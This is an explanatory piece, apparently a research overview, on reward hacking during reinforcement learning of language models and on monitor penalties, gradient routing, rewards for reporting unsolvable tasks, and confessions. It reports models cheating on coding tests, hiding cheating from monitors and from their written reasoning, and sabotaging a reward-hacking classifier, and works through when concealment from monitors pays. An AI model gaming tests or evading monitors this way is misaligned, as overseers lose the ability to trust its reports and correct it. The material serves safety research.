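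Filtering out particular words may not remove every trace of a scorer's preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a copy of the same starting model judged them. Kim and Choi had given this judge a preference for a certain animal through instructions or fine-tuning. Although the lists could not contain the animal's name, training with GRPO shifted the policy's preference towards that animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The effect was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the policy's choices when asked directly hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

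## Penalties for cheating that a monitor detects

OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a reward only after training. Other faults, such as cheating on coding tests, are predictable enough for developers to look for them in every rollout. They use a monitor, which may be a language model, a keyword search or a probe (a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input). When the monitor flags a rollout, the training code lowers the reward:

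R = r_task − c × m

Here r_task is the reward for the task, m is 1 if the monitor flags the rollout and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the monitor flags the rollout, whereas a rubric or rule score grades every answer.

*Steering RL Training* describes a set-up in which Qwen3-4B could either solve programming problems or cheat on them. Without a countermeasure, the model learned to cheat in every run within about 100 steps, and then cheated 79% of the time.

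*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares three ways to use a monitor. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the score passes a cut-off, which the researchers set so that it flags 5% of honest rollouts. Screening drops flagged rollouts from the update.

### The expected reward of cheating

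If cheating gains g, the monitor detects it with probability p and detection costs c, the average reward for cheating is

g − p × c

A solution is worth 1, so honest work earns h on average, where h is the chance of solving the task. The table compares an easy task with a hard one, using a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1.5. The policy can cheat obviously, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, or less visibly, which it catches 30% of the time.

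| Behaviour | Easy task (h = 0.8) | Hard task (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cheating | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Less visible cheating | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Honest work | 0.80 | 0.10 |

On the easy task, honest work now gets the highest reward, so the penalty does what the developer wanted. On the hard task, the less visible cheating gets the highest reward. Both kinds of cheating earned 1 before the penalty, so it introduced the incentive to choose the less visible kind.

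Honest work is the best option only if the penalty c exceeds (g − h) / p. For the less visible cheating on the hard task, this threshold is 3. If the monitor caught that cheating only 3% of the time, the threshold would be 30. A larger penalty also makes avoiding detection more valuable, because lowering p by 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.1 × c.

False alarms raise the minimum penalty further. If the monitor flags honest work with probability f, the penalty must exceed (g − h) / (p − f). In the example, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the minimum from 3 to 3.6. If the monitor flags honest work as often as it flags cheating, no penalty is large enough.

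Under GRPO, the size of the penalty can have no effect on the update, as happens with other weights when the main score is tied. If all four rollouts for a hard problem cheat successfully and the monitor catches three, any penalty above zero makes the update treat the fourth as if it were the only correct answer. The group contains no honest work to favour, so the update makes the undetected rollout more probable.

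### When the incentive favours concealment

Bengio, Metger and Baum (2026) apply this reasoning to agents in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. They assume that an agent earns a reward for completing its mission and loses some of it when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. They also assume that violating the rules still earns more on average than respecting them (g − p × c > h in the notation above).

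Under these conditions, reward optimisation can favour a policy that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what the developers want. It can similarly favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent argues its way to a convenient conclusion, even if the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning. Separate safety training may not correct this, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training can learn to respect the rules only during safety training. More training could then make the agent less safe. A better monitor would help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive.

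The argument depends heavily on the assumption that violations still earn more reward than honest work. In the easy task above they don't, so the same reasoning predicts honest work there. An incentive also doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the behaviour, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses the example of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Hochberg points out that the incident does not show that training against a monitor had selected for concealment.

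Hochberg's mathematical model predicts when a penalty leads to concealment. For each task, the policy can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating at some loss of net reward, or report that the task is unsolvable. The penalty cancels the reward for any cheating that the monitor detects. Concealed cheating then replaces open cheating if concealment reduces net reward by less than the penalty would, and if concealed cheating still yields a higher net reward than honest work. A policy that can distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't usually conceals cheating only on those it can't. A less certain policy also does so on solvable tasks that look too hard.

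The model also predicts a delay, because concealed cheating is rare at first. The time concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating grows with the logarithm of the initial ratio of open to concealed cheating, so overtaking takes only three times as long from a ratio of 1,000 as from a ratio of 10. A penalty can therefore seem to work for a while before it fails. Hochberg chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real training runs.

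The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, are more optimistic about large penalties. They start from the economics of law enforcement, where misconduct isn't worthwhile if the expected sanction exceeds the gain, so heavy sanctions can make up for rare inspections. A person's wealth limits how large a fine can be, but a developer can set any penalty in a training reward. They find that rare audits deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts at concealment and the agent can't learn in advance when audits will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence, developers have to reduce the gain from cheating or make concealment harder.

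This result may not hold for GRPO, which limits the effect of a large penalty. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, eight cheat successfully and eight try honestly and fail, and an audit catches 2% of cheating rollouts. The expected-reward formula implies that a penalty above 50 should deter cheating. But in 85% of such groups no rollout is caught, and each cheating rollout gets an advantage of about 1. In a group with one caught rollout, that rollout gets about −3.8 even if the penalty is a million, and the other 15 get about 0.25 each, whether they cheated or not. Averaged over all groups, cheating still gets an advantage of about 0.8. Removing the division by the standard deviation would restore the effect of a large penalty, but the updates would be very noisy.

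### Experiments in which penalties reduced cheating

Penalties often work if they are large enough. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests a monitor for shortcuts in generated code. Some of the training problems had a visible test with a wrong expected value, so only a shortcut could pass it. With a penalty weight of 10, the trained policy cheated in 1.5% of attempts on new problems and passed honestly in 30.8%. With a weight of 1, it cheated in 30% to 39% of attempts after 120 steps, depending on the monitor. With a weight of 0.5, it cheated in 81% of attempts with the paper's own monitor and 53% with one based on the model's self-reports.

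The small weights fail because a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure. If a shortcut scores 1, an honest failure scores 0 and the penalty is 0.5, a detected shortcut still scores 0.5.

The amount of cheating also depended on the quality of the monitor. When training continued to step 360 with a weight of 1, cheating fell to 0.0% with the paper's monitor but was 50.9% with the self-report monitor. With the penalties, 16% to 17% of attempts were honest solutions that passed hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% under plain GRPO.

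The comparison of progressive penalties, thresholds and screening supports the same conclusion. For each run, the researchers divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before reward hacking emerged. Policies in runs with a larger ratio tended to cheat less later, with a correlation of −0.65. The ratio explains less than half of the variation between runs.

As with the KL estimate, it matters whether the code puts the monitor's output in the reward or in the loss. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested both with monitors that stayed frozen during training. With two different monitors, reward penalties kept hacking low in all three runs. The researchers then checked the monitors by passing 553 labelled responses through the trained models. The monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking responses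 after training with reward penalties, with few false alarms, but flagged none of them after training with a loss term, in any of the 12 combinations of monitor and random seed.

A likely reason is that a loss term sends gradients through the monitor, so training can change the monitor's output without changing the behaviour. A reward penalty only changes which rollouts training reinforces. However, the check used responses that the researchers supplied, so it shows that the monitors could still recognise known kinds of cheating but is weaker evidence about any new kinds the policy might have learned.

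Hochberg's reanalysis of a larger experiment, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, provides further support. *The Obfuscation Atlas* rewarded coding models for passing one visible test and penalised them when a probe detected signs of deception. Hochberg compared how often each model's code passed the visible test with how often it passed all the tests. The original study classed a policy as deceptive if this gap exceeded 30 percentage points.

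| Weight of the probe penalty | Runs | Share with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

Large gaps were less common in runs with larger penalties, the opposite of what we would expect if penalties simply taught models to hide cheating. But a low probe score was not good evidence of honest code. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a low score, and 75 of those still had a gap of more than 10 points. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also includes scores based on the original model's activations, which training could not have altered. Of the 67 runs that scored low on both checks, 33 had gaps above 10 points, and all 33 had used a weak KL penalty. A gap does not prove deliberate cheating, since code with an honest mistake can pass one test and fail others.

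Penalties may also prevent harm outside the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had been told how to cheat and then learned to do so in coding environments used to train Claude. As Hochberg recounts, the models also became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers asked the main model to write a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the classifier in 12% of trials. Standard safety training made the models behave well in chat-like tests but not on agentic tasks.

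This rise in wider misalignment did not occur in a run that penalised hacking. The simplest explanation is that the policy had less cheating to generalise from. If so, the protection depends on the monitor catching most of the cheating, and may be lost if the penalty shifts the policy to kinds the monitor doesn't detect. The rise in misalignment also seems to vary between set-ups. In a related study at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom found low misalignment rates on all but one evaluation.

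### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and these thoughts often mention cheating openly. A monitor can use this reasoning to detect cheating, but a penalty on the reasoning can make the policy stop mentioning the cheating without making it stop cheating.

This happened when Google's penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered a model's reasoning. The run, which Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes in section 3.4.5.2, was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

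| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

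Google also examined a comparable run in which the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because hacking often increases during training for other reasons.

Under GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a penalty triggered by the answer also makes the reasoning before it less probable. A monitor that sees only the answer could therefore put indirect pressure on the reasoning. In Google's comparison run, any such pressure was too weak to change how often the model mentioned hacking.

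OpenAI had earlier reported a similar result, in which a model trained for a long time under a penalty kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. According to Hochberg, OpenAI now does not change the reward of a rollout that its misalignment monitors flag, because a penalty could select for concealment. Google also does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why.

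### Confining what the policy learns from flagged rollouts

Developers can use a monitor's verdict without putting it in the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which lets the policy learn from flagged rollouts but stores what it learns from them in a part of the network that developers later delete.

GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to a frozen model. One is the retain adapter and the other the forget adapter. Training then works as follows:

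1. The policy answers with both adapters switched on, and every rollout keeps its full reward, even if the monitor flags it.
2. Rollouts without a flag update both adapters.
3. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with a gradient twice the usual size.
4. The retain adapter also trains alone on separate "anchor" problems, ideally ones that offer no way to cheat.
5. After training, developers remove the forget adapter.

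The code excludes flagged rollouts from the baseline because their high rewards would otherwise make honest rollouts look worse than average. A cheating rollout earns g whether or not the monitor catches it, so the policy no longer gains anything by lowering p.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating. Their monitor caught every instance of one kind and none of the other two. With a reward penalty, the policy stopped using the detectable kind entirely but cheated in another way on about 26% of problems, so the monitor would have shown a cheating rate of zero. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula predicts when p is zero.

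With GRAFT, the policy used the detectable kind of cheating in up to 38% of rollouts during training. Removing the forget adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that ruled out cheating, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The same procedure without the monitor directing the updates produced a model that still cheated about 22% of the time, so removing half of the new neurons was not enough by itself.

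GRAFT may prevent undetected cheating partly because detectable cheating can already earn the full reward. Other kinds then offer no advantage and may never emerge, as happened with the puzzles. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some toy environments where undetected cheating occurred throughout training. The forget adapter may also learn something general about cheating, so that undetected cases change the retain adapter less, but the evidence for this is limited.

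A larger test used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained cheating, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt explicitly told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without such a prompt, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, so GRAFT's advantage was much less clear. Each method had only one training run.

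For *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. They also stress that the experiments used small models. The monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules, and every task took a single turn. GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task, partly because useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and disappear with it. If the policy starts to cheat on every rollout, it has no honest solutions left to learn from. In two of six toy environments, leaving out the anchor problems reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero.

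### Removing the gain or paying for an honest report

Another option is to reduce g. If developers repair the test that a cheat exploits, the cheat earns nothing whether or not a monitor detects it. In Hochberg's model, this never makes concealment the best choice. In practice, developers repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, so undetected flaws remain.

Developers can also make giving up more attractive by paying the policy to report that a task is unsolvable. They have to check some of these reports, or the policy could collect the payment on every task. In Hochberg's model, the average payment for a report is

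r × (1 − σ × h)

where r is the payment, σ is the share of reports that developers check, and h is now the chance that the task is solvable. A false report that fails the check earns nothing.

In the earlier example, less visible cheating earned 0.55. With a payment of 0.7 and checks on 20% of reports, reporting the hard task earns 0.69, which beats both cheating and honest work. Reporting the easy task earns 0.59, less than the 0.80 for honest work. But the policy would report any task with less than a 61% chance of being solvable, and so give up on many tasks of medium difficulty that it could have solved. Checking 39% of reports lowers that threshold to 55%. Checking more than 39% makes cheating the best option again for some tasks of medium difficulty.

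In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, the outcome depended on when the reward for reporting began. When it began together with the penalty, reporting failed to replace concealed cheating in about half the runs with a simple optimiser and in all runs with Adam, the optimiser family most language models use. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is introducing a reward of this kind for models that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

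### Confessions

OpenAI has also tested a separate reward for admitting to misbehaviour in a "confession", which its *How confessions can keep language models honest* defines as a second output after the main answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, GPT-5 Thinking answered the user as usual, and a separate system message then asked it to report how well it had followed its instructions, whether it had cut corners and what it was unsure about. The reward for this report depended only on its honesty.

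The model keeps its reward for the main answer no matter what it confesses. OpenAI's *Why we are excited about confessions* compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. Subtracting a penalty for each admission would teach the model not to admit anything.

However, this design does nothing to discourage cheating. With an honesty reward of 0.5 and the hard task from before, a policy that cheats and admits it earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. One that cheats and lies about it also earns 1.5 if the judge is fooled, but only 1 if the judge detects the lie. Honest work with an honest report earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Confessing is therefore the safer choice for a policy that has cheated, but cheating still earns more than honest work.

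The results fit this calculation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model broke a rule and then failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases in stress tests. When OpenAI trained the model against a weak judge, the model got better at fooling the judge in its answers, while its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

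The honesty reward still needs a judge that can recognise a false report. An admission is fairly easy to check because it identifies what to look for, but checking a claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as grading the original answer. The policy also has to be able to detect its own wrongdoing. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the method with a model of about 8 billion parameters and found that confessions became more honest with training, but that this depended heavily on the model's ability to verify its own work. The confessions stayed honest when instructions pressured the model to conceal things, but not under an explicit jailbreak.

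Agents can also report their own misbehaviour as it happens. In work for OpenAI, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool whenever it covertly misbehaved (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*). The rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6% across 15 environments unlike those in training, and the model kept its general abilities. It was trained on cases where it was told to misbehave, but it also reported misbehaviour it had not been told to commit.
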